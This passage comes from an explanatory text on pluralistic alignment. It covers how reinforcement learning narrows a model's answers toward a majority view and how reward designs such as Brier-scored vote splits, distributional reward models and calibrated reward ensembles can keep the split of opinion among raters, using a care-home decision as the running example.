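Whether a narrow range of answers is a fault depends on what the developers want. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent several views.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | In the care home case |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers, often within one response | Makes the case for the move and the case for support at home |
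| Steerable | Adopts a particular perspective faithfully on request | Advises from the viewpoint of a family that values caring for parents at home |
| Distributional | Gives answers in the same proportions as a chosen population | Recommends the move in 60% of conversations and home support in 40% |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the definition excludes the rest. Distributional pluralism instead requires choosing a population, because 60% of a country may favor the move while only 30% of some community does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore asks researchers to name the people whose judgments define success.

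A model can have one kind without the others. If it describes both options for the daughter and then always recommends the move, it covers the reasonable views in each response, but its recommendations don't match the proportions of views in the population. Jang and colleagues tested only the distributional kind.

Reinforcement learning can also make answers broader. One of the two rubrics for the care home question gave most weight to making the case for each option, so training against it would reward a model for covering both. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model trained to present several perspectives. Ordinary RLHF may already broaden answers too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that RLHF is compatible with Overton pluralism because long answers usually present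 a few perspectives, while Sorensen and colleagues say the effect needs more study.

### How training amplifies a majority

Distributional pluralism is the hardest kind to reconcile with reinforcement learning, and the mathematics shows why. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the standard objective, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, R(y) is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy satisfies

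π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

For two answers, A and B, this is the earlier rule for RLHF, with rewards in place of scores:

final odds of A = starting odds of A × e^((R(A) − R(B))/β).

Suppose the starting model recommends the care home and home support equally often, and the penalty weight is 0.1. If the dataset stores "care home" as the right answer, the checker gives a reward of 1 for recommending the care home and 0 for recommending home support. The final odds in favor of the care home are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

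A developer who wants to respect the minority might replace the checker with a perfectly calibrated judge that rewards each recommendation with its true vote share, 0.6 for the care home and 0.4 for home support. The final odds are then e^2, or about 7 to 1, so the trained model recommends the care home 88% of the time. The table shows other cases with the same penalty weight.

| Rewards for care home and home support | Starting model | Best policy after training |
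|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 99.995% and 0.005% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 50% and 50% | 88% and 12% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 10% and 90% | 45% and 55% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% |

The judge in the second row makes no mistake, but training maximizes its scores and doesn't require the policy to give each recommendation in proportion to its score. Without the optional penalty, the best policy under either of the first two rewards recommends the care home every time.

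Adjusting the penalty helps only partly, because the right weight differs from question to question and depends on what the starting model already prefers. A weight of 0.49 would turn a 60–40 vote into the same proportions of answers, but it would turn a 90–10 vote into about 84–16. Developers often use much smaller weights. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of 0.001, and at that weight even a 51–49 vote would produce odds of e^20, or nearly 500 million to 1.

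These figures describe the optimum, and a real training run usually stops well before it. They show the direction in which further training pushes.

### When several answers earn full marks

A checker can also accept more than one answer, as when a rubric gives both recommendations the full reward. The formula then leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the starting model recommended the care home nine times as often as the alternative, the best policy does too, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio.

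In practice, models' answers often become less varied even when all correct answers earn the same reward. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out this gap between the formula and what researchers observe after RLVR. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation based on how training proceeds. Suppose that in 100 sampled answers, 60 recommend the care home, 30 recommend home support and 10 fail the check. Training reinforces each passing answer by the same small amount, but it reinforces "care home" 60 times and "home support" only 30 times. "Care home" then appears even more often in the next round and gets a larger share of the reinforcement.

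In the paper's simplified model of GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the most common acceptable answer eventually gets all the probability, even though any mixture of acceptable answers would earn the same reward. The proof leaves out the penalty for drifting and the way a change to one answer affects others in a real network, so it doesn't show how far a particular model will narrow.

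Researchers explain the narrowing differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, an effect that the penalty only counteracts. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to a badly chosen target and argue that the collapsed result correctly solves the problem as stated. When they changed the rewards to favor rare but good answers, variety increased without a loss of quality, on tasks with and without checkable answers, so at least some of the narrowing in their experiments was avoidable.

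### How alike models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of narrow answers to open-ended questions. They collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 responses from each model to each request. They then converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical.

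When a model answered the same request multiple times, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced exactly the same sentence.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question how to interpret these numbers. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for responses to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they will score much higher than that even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 about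 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the first comparison suggested.

The paper's leading example was a request for a metaphor about time, and most models replied that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the responses. But they point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often people would do so under the same conditions. The critics tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, then discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

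Rewording the request also changed the result. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The models could evidently still produce some alternatives that their default answers rarely included.

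*Artificial Hivemind* can't show what RLVR contributes, because it compares finished models rather than versions of one model before and after a training stage. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, and shared training data and alignment methods are among the possibilities.

They also had 25 people say which response was better in each of 500 pairs. The scores from reward models and AI judges correlated less with the average human rating when people disagreed or considered the responses similar in quality. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to be lower in subsets where the ratings vary less. Still, if a reward model gives different scores to two responses that people like equally, the exponential formula turns that error into a strong preference.

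### RLVR on moral dilemmas

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to moral questions. They expected methods designed to preserve several good answers to work better on these questions than methods that maximize reward, but found that they did not.

The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with human-written rubrics. One part presents practical dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a particular ethical theory. During training, a judge model with 1.7 billion parameters, itself trained on GPT-5's assessments, checked responses against each criterion. Its assessments matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the practical part and 69% on the theoretical part.

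The main comparison was between DAPO, a reward-maximizing method related to GRPO, and FlowRL, which is designed to spread probability over many high-reward answers. The table gives the average rubric score of eight responses, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Practical, Qwen | Practical, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
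| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

FlowRL scored lower than DAPO and higher than GRPO in every column, and both of those algorithms maximize reward. The results therefore show that preserving variety isn't necessary for a high score, but they don't isolate its effect, because the algorithms differ in other respects.

The score also doesn't measure variety, so a model that gave the same excellent response eight times would get full marks. FlowRL's target is an exponential of the reward rather than directly proportional to it, so a setting that sharpens the target can concentrate nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answers, much as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

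The researchers mapped 500 high-scoring responses per question by meaning to see whether moral questions have many good answers. In the six cases they show, responses to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while responses to moral dilemmas gathered around one. They conclude that good moral answers are less varied than good solutions in mathematics. But the responses were selected by reward, so if the rubric or the small judge gives higher scores to one style of answer, the high-scoring responses will look alike whether or not people would accept others.

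One example shows how uniform the answers were. A brand sends a fashion blogger a poor-quality dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review. The researchers print two responses from each of three methods, including FlowRL. All six weigh the advantages of a positive review against those of an honest one, then recommend an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

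Each response covers both sides, so the model shows some Overton pluralism, but its recommendation never varies. This may be no loss, since most people would probably accept the compromise, and the experiment doesn't show that a sizable minority would advise the blogger to mislead readers. The care home question would be a harder test, because informed people recommend different things. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to "the current reward construction" and call for tests with other rewards. A study that compared the range of recommendations with human votes, before and after RLVR, would test more directly whether training narrows value judgments.

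### When one position is better

Taking one position is often the right behavior. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, a model that argued both sides would mislead them, and Sorensen and colleagues' definition of Overton pluralism excludes unreasonable answers for that reason. People also ask for advice because they want help deciding, and a list of considerations may leave the daughter no closer to a decision.

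Under distributional pluralism, a model might recommend the care home in 60% of conversations, so two daughters in identical circumstances could receive opposite advice by chance. Neither would learn that the model could have answered differently. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey needs this variation, but it can be arbitrary when the model is giving advice.

Consistency matters most when irrelevant details could affect the verdict. Madur presented ten moral scenarios in three versions each, which varied characteristics such as race, nationality or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict between versions in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with reasoning. Inconsistency was lower with reasoning in three of the five models and higher in none. Ten scenarios are too few for precise estimates, and consistent verdicts can still be unfair, but few people would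 object to losing this kind of variety.

Taking a single position does more harm when more people hear it. A human adviser who always recommends the care home influences a few families, who can easily find another adviser with a different view. A model that millions consult could turn a 60–40 split of opinion into nearly unanimous advice, and a second model may well give the same answer.

A response can take a position and still report disagreement. If a daughter asks whether her parent should move to a care home or get support at home, the model might recommend the care home, explain why, and add that about four in ten people would choose support at home, usually because they put more weight on familiar surroundings. The daughter gets a clear recommendation and learns why she might reject it. To write that response honestly, the model has to know roughly how people split, and rewarding it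 for a verdict that matches the label doesn't teach it that.

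## Checkable targets that keep the split among raters

A program can check a predicted vote split as easily as a predicted winner. Suppose an AI judge compares two responses and predicts the shares of raters who would prefer A, prefer B, or call a tie. A fixed formula then computes a reward from these three shares and the actual votes in the dataset. The reward is still verifiable, but computing it doesn't require reducing the votes to a single winner.

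### Scoring a predicted split

With three possible votes, the Brier penalty is the sum of three squared errors:

penalty = (p_A − v_A)² + (p_B − v_B)² + (p_tie − v_tie)².

Each p is a share that the judge states, and v is 1 for the option that a randomly drawn rater chose and 0 for the other two. For the ten raters who split 5–3–2, a judge that states 50%, 30% and 20% gets a penalty of 0.38 if the drawn vote is "A", 0.78 if it is "B" and 0.98 if it is a tie, for an average of 0.62. A developer who stores the full split can set each v to the raters' actual share instead of using a single vote.

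| Forecast for A, B and tie | Average penalty against one random vote | Penalty against the full split |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.62 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The columns differ by 0.62 in every row, so the same forecast scores best in both. The third row shows the forecast a judge would learn from data without the two ties. It scores slightly worse than a forecast that gives all three outcomes equal probability.

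A similar reward works for a judge that gives only a verdict. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, minus the probability that the model gave to its answer. Suppose raters vote 50% for "A", 30% for "B" and 20% for "tie", while the judge answers "A" 80% of the time, "B" 15% and "tie" 5%. An "A" matches a random vote half the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 on average, while "B" and "tie" each earn 0.15. Training makes "A" less common until the judge's verdicts match the raters' split, where each verdict earns zero on average. In three training runs, this reward gave a calibration error of 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy. Like the Brier penalty, it recovers the split only when the training data contains individual votes.

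Developers with a fixed budget must choose between more pairs and more votes per pair. Li and colleagues, who trained judges to state vote shares, compared 50,000 prompts with one vote each against 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward on the larger set gave squared errors of 0.076 and 0.089 for the two judges. The best results from supervised training on the smaller set were 0.097 and 0.103. The researchers attribute the lower errors to the greater variety of prompts, but the training method also differed, and the votes came from simulated personas. They also tested the judges on 1,000 items with three human raters each, and the larger judge matched the majority 73.2% of the time. Because that test measured only agreement with the majority, it doesn't show whether the stated shares matched how people's votes split.

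Image classification provides better evidence from real votes. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used 10,000 photos for which the full spread of people's labels is known. A model trained on majority labels had a calibration error of 0.070, compared with 0.019 for models trained on vote shares or on one randomly drawn vote at a time. Accuracy differed by about one percentage point.

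With five votes per photo, training on a newly drawn vote in each pass through the data worked slightly better than training on the observed shares. But keeping the same drawn vote for 50 passes raised the log penalty from 0.50 to 0.67. A model trained on a small dataset with one vote per item may therefore memorize those votes, even though single votes preserve the split in theory. The experiments used photos and supervised training, so the effects may differ in size for preferences.

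### How uncertain a small vote is

If three of five raters prefer A, the observed share is 60%, but the true share in the population could be much lower or higher. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, assuming the raters are a random sample of that population.

| Votes for A | Plausible range for the population |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

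Five raters would split 3–2 for A about 20% of the time if 80% of people preferred A, and about 13% of the time if only 30% did. To estimate that share to within 10 percentage points either way, a developer needs roughly 92 raters per pair, or 920,000 votes for a dataset of 10,000 pairs.

Training doesn't require such precision on every pair, because a model can learn from many similar ones. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, prove that having few raters adds the same amount to the expected squared error whatever the model predicts. So with enough pairs, the model that best fits the noisy votes is also the closest to the true shares.

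The constant does matter in testing. If the true share is 60% and each pair has five votes, a perfect forecaster would seem to be off by about 22 points. A developer can estimate this error and subtract it if each test pair has at least two votes. With only one, the developer can't tell disagreement among raters from a bad forecast.

### A spread of scores for each response

RLHF needs a score for every new response, but a vote split describes only one pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues, who released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also built reward models that predict a spread of scores. One version gives each response a normal distribution, whose mean represents the response's general appeal and whose variance represents how much raters differ about it. Two responses tie if their scores differ by less than 0.5. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference,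 and a larger one as a significant preference. The model can then predict how many raters will give each answer, and training moves those predictions towards all the recorded votes.

This can separate indifference from disagreement among raters, which a single score can't do. Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 38% of raters will call it a tie and 13% will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, divided equally between the two responses.

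HelpSteer2 also trained a classifier to predict what share of raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. A response that half the raters score 1 and half score 5 has the same average as one that everyone scores 3, but the classifier can represent the difference.

These models were better than single-score models at detecting contested pairs. On MultiPref, the AUROC (the probability of ranking a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one) was 0.458 for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels and 0.615 for the mean-and-variance model. On HelpSteer2, the classifier reached 0.648, about 0.16 above the best single-score model. The mean-and-variance model agreed with individual votes as often as the Bradley–Terry models did, while the classifier was about two points less accurate.

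How the model uses the votes matters as much as whether it includes a variance. An earlier mean-and-variance method, which ignored ties and preference strength, scored only 0.549 on MultiPref and matched 53.3% of votes.

With an AUROC of 0.648, these models still get more than a third of such comparisons wrong, so they are better suited to finding pairs that need more votes than to replacing the votes. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 had responses that differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred compliance in all 21. The researchers suggest removing such prompts from general benchmarks. They didn't train a language model with the new rewards. A developer who does will have to decide how to use the variance, because maximizing only the mean would reduce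 the reward to a single score again.

A model can also output a spread of scores that doesn't reflect disagreement among raters. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model for images that assigns a probability to each score, but these probabilities represent the model's uncertainty about the right score. If all raters would give an image a 4 but the model is uncertain whether it deserves a 3 or a 5, the spread will still be wide.

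### Marking every acceptable answer

Raters could also mark all the answers they find reasonable, and a program could check whether the model's answer is among them. In the earlier example of a sarcastic remark about a politician, 70% of raters would accept "toxic" and 80% would accept "not toxic" if they could mark both. Both verdicts earn a reward of 1 if the cutoff is acceptance by at least half the raters, but only "not toxic" does if the cutoff is 75%.

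Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use a check of this kind to evaluate judges in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of their work on rating indeterminacy. The same check could be used as a training reward. It wouldn't penalize a model for giving a less popular answer that most people accept, but it wouldn't preserve the share of raters who accept each answer. An answer that 51% accept gets the same reward as one that 99% accept, and when two answers both get the full reward, training may still drift towards one of them. To preserve the shares, a developer could have the judge predict what share of raters would accept each answer and apply a Brier penalty to each prediction.

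Better-designed questions can reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per item was as useful as three for choosing a judge, provided that raters could answer "maybe" when both "yes" and "no" seemed reasonable.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trains models on sets of right answers. An 8-billion-parameter model reads a patient's symptoms, writes three different diagnoses and earns a point for each one on the list of plausible diagnoses. A second version also states a confidence for each diagnosis, such as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, and receives a Brier penalty.

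The model trained with the simpler reward scored 0.79 for correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.62 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. The accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses at once also lowered its first-diagnosis accuracy to 42%, but raised its score per set only to 0.67. First-answer accuracy doesn't always fall, and on programming tasks it rose from 29% to 49%.

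If a reward counts the correct answers in a set of fixed size, a model has no reason to stop at one when only one is acceptable. *A²Search* (2025) describes a reward based on the F1 score, which falls when a model leaves out valid answers or adds wrong ones. Its training pipeline automatically finds alternative answers to factual questions and checks them against evidence. A developer can't do the same for wedding toasts, because whether a toast counts as acceptable depends on who the raters are and how many of them have to approve.

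### Several reward functions

A developer can also keep several reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking of responses. These could be trained separately for each group of raters, such as an age group or a country. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may provide too little data. Their alternative uses only the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair. They call a weighted collection of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that prefer a response equals that response's share of raters.

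In the earlier example of ten raters, six rank three responses A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. Two reward functions with those rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, reproduce the vote shares exactly: 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C, and 100% for B over C. A single Bradley–Terry score ranked B first, so it wrongly predicted that B would beat A.

The functions need not correspond to real groups, because different populations can produce identical votes on pairs. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, even though B is nobody's favorite in the first population and half the people's favorite in the second. Halpern and colleagues note that developers would have to ask raters for fuller rankings to tell such populations apart.

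Finding a perfectly calibrated collection of reward functions is provably computationally hard, even for one prompt, but a small collection can come close. The number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed average squared error. The practical method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains each later model on the remaining error, and adjusts the weights after each addition. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four models had lower error than any single reward function that always names a winner could achieve.

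Beating the single-function limit is easy when opinion is closely divided. A function that always names a winner has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a pair that splits raters 60–40. Two functions with opposite rankings and equal weights would predict 50% for every pair, for an error of just 0.01 here. Based on the average majority shares that the paper reports, this uninformative combination would beat the limit by about 0.12 on MultiPref and about 0.01 on HelpSteer2. It would miss the limit by about 0.09 on a set of Reddit summaries, where raters agree more, so success on that dataset is stronger evidence that the method learned something about the votes. The comparison also leaves out a single model that outputs probabilities, which the limit doesn't apply to.

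The collection's main advantage is that it can preserve the split among raters however far the models are trained. Suppose one language model learns from a reward function that favors the care home and another from a function that favors home support. Each may end up recommending its favored option every time. If a developer picks between them at random, using the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, the advice still follows the 60–40 split. The developer could instead show the daughter both answers or let her choose which model to ask. All of these options require training and running several models. Halpern and colleagues tested only how differently the reward functions rank responses, not models trained on them.

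They also prove that removing reward functions that clash with most raters reduces calibration by only a limited amount. This protects against extreme views, but a small minority with consistent and reasonable tastes might count as an outlier by the same measure.

### Comparisons that don't reduce to one score

Votes on pairs can go in a circle. If one third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No single score per response can represent this. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward model that can. In its simplest form, each response is a point on a circle at an angle θ, and

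score of response i against response j = sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Three points spaced evenly around the circle each beat one neighbor and lose to the other. The full model uses three such comparisons, which seem to correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. During training, the method compares each of eight sampled responses with the other seven on every dimension, puts the three results on a common scale and takes their weighted sum. If the differences between responses become concentrated in one dimension, the method reduces its weight.

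This training gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. With one dimension instead of three, the win rate was 44.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra dimensions. An AI judge decided the wins, and the experiments used one starting model and one preference dataset.

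These results support keeping aspects of quality separate, but the aspects aren't groups of people. Umer and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model's probabilities matched the votes of divided raters. The method also combines the three comparisons into one number before it updates the language model, so someone who cares mostly about directness gets the same answers as everyone else.

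In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train models to match distributions, using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, individual people's ratings, poems and random draws. Each training text describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source. The model learns to predict each output from those before it, under the log penalty. Because the outputs vary, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving each possible output the same probability as the source does.

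The researchers compared Spectrum Tuning with the pretrained models and with the developers' instruction-tuned versions, on seven datasets and three model families. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The instruction-tuned versions matched it less well than the pretrained models in 20 of the 21.

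A model can improve in this way even if its accuracy is lower. When 12-billion-parameter Gemma models predicted which chatbot response a particular person would prefer, the Spectrum-tuned model was right 38.6% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 44.6%. But the Spectrum-tuned model had a lower log penalty, 1.43 against 4.94, because the instruction-tuned model was confident in many wrong predictions.

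Spectrum-tuned models did worse on general tasks than instruction-tuned ones and often missed specific requirements such as a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that performing well in chat and accurately reproducing the spread of people's answers may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each. A developer could use one model to estimate how people would split and another to write the response.

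### From a split to a decision

When preferences split 60–40, a model still needs a rule for deciding what to write to the daughter who asks about a care home. It could recommend the option most people prefer. It could do the same but also describe the alternative if at least 25% prefer it. More cautiously, it could present both options without a recommendation unless two thirds agree. At 60–40, each rule leads to a different response.

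A majority label also makes this choice, by applying the first rule before training begins, usually without anyone writing the rule down. If a developer keeps the votes and publishes the rule, a critic can object to the 25% or the two thirds, and the developer can change either number without asking the raters again. Guerdan and colleagues call such a cutoff "a policy determination". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining labels as a voting problem, in which some rules return a set of winners and others return a full distribution.

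Rules with cutoffs are unreliable when there are few raters. Suppose 40% of people prefer home support, and the response must mention any option that at least 25% of raters prefer. With five raters, there is a 34% chance that at most one prefers home support and the response leaves it out. With 25 raters, the chance of leaving it out is about 7%. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population for 30% of items.

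Votes are also the wrong basis for some decisions. A false medical claim is unacceptable even if 40% of raters like it. On some highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues advise a neutral answer or even a refusal. Vote shares still leave out how much the outcome matters to each person, as in the Pell Grant example.

The rule also has to specify how much each rater's vote counts. Suppose 20% of the raters in the care home survey have looked after a parent with dementia, and 30% of them favor the care home, compared with 67.5% of everyone else, so 60% favor it overall. If the developer decides that experienced caregivers should have half the total weight, the share falls to 49% and the care home loses its majority. Anyone with the individual votes and a note of each rater's experience can redo this calculation, but someone with only the label "care home" would have to run the survey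 again.
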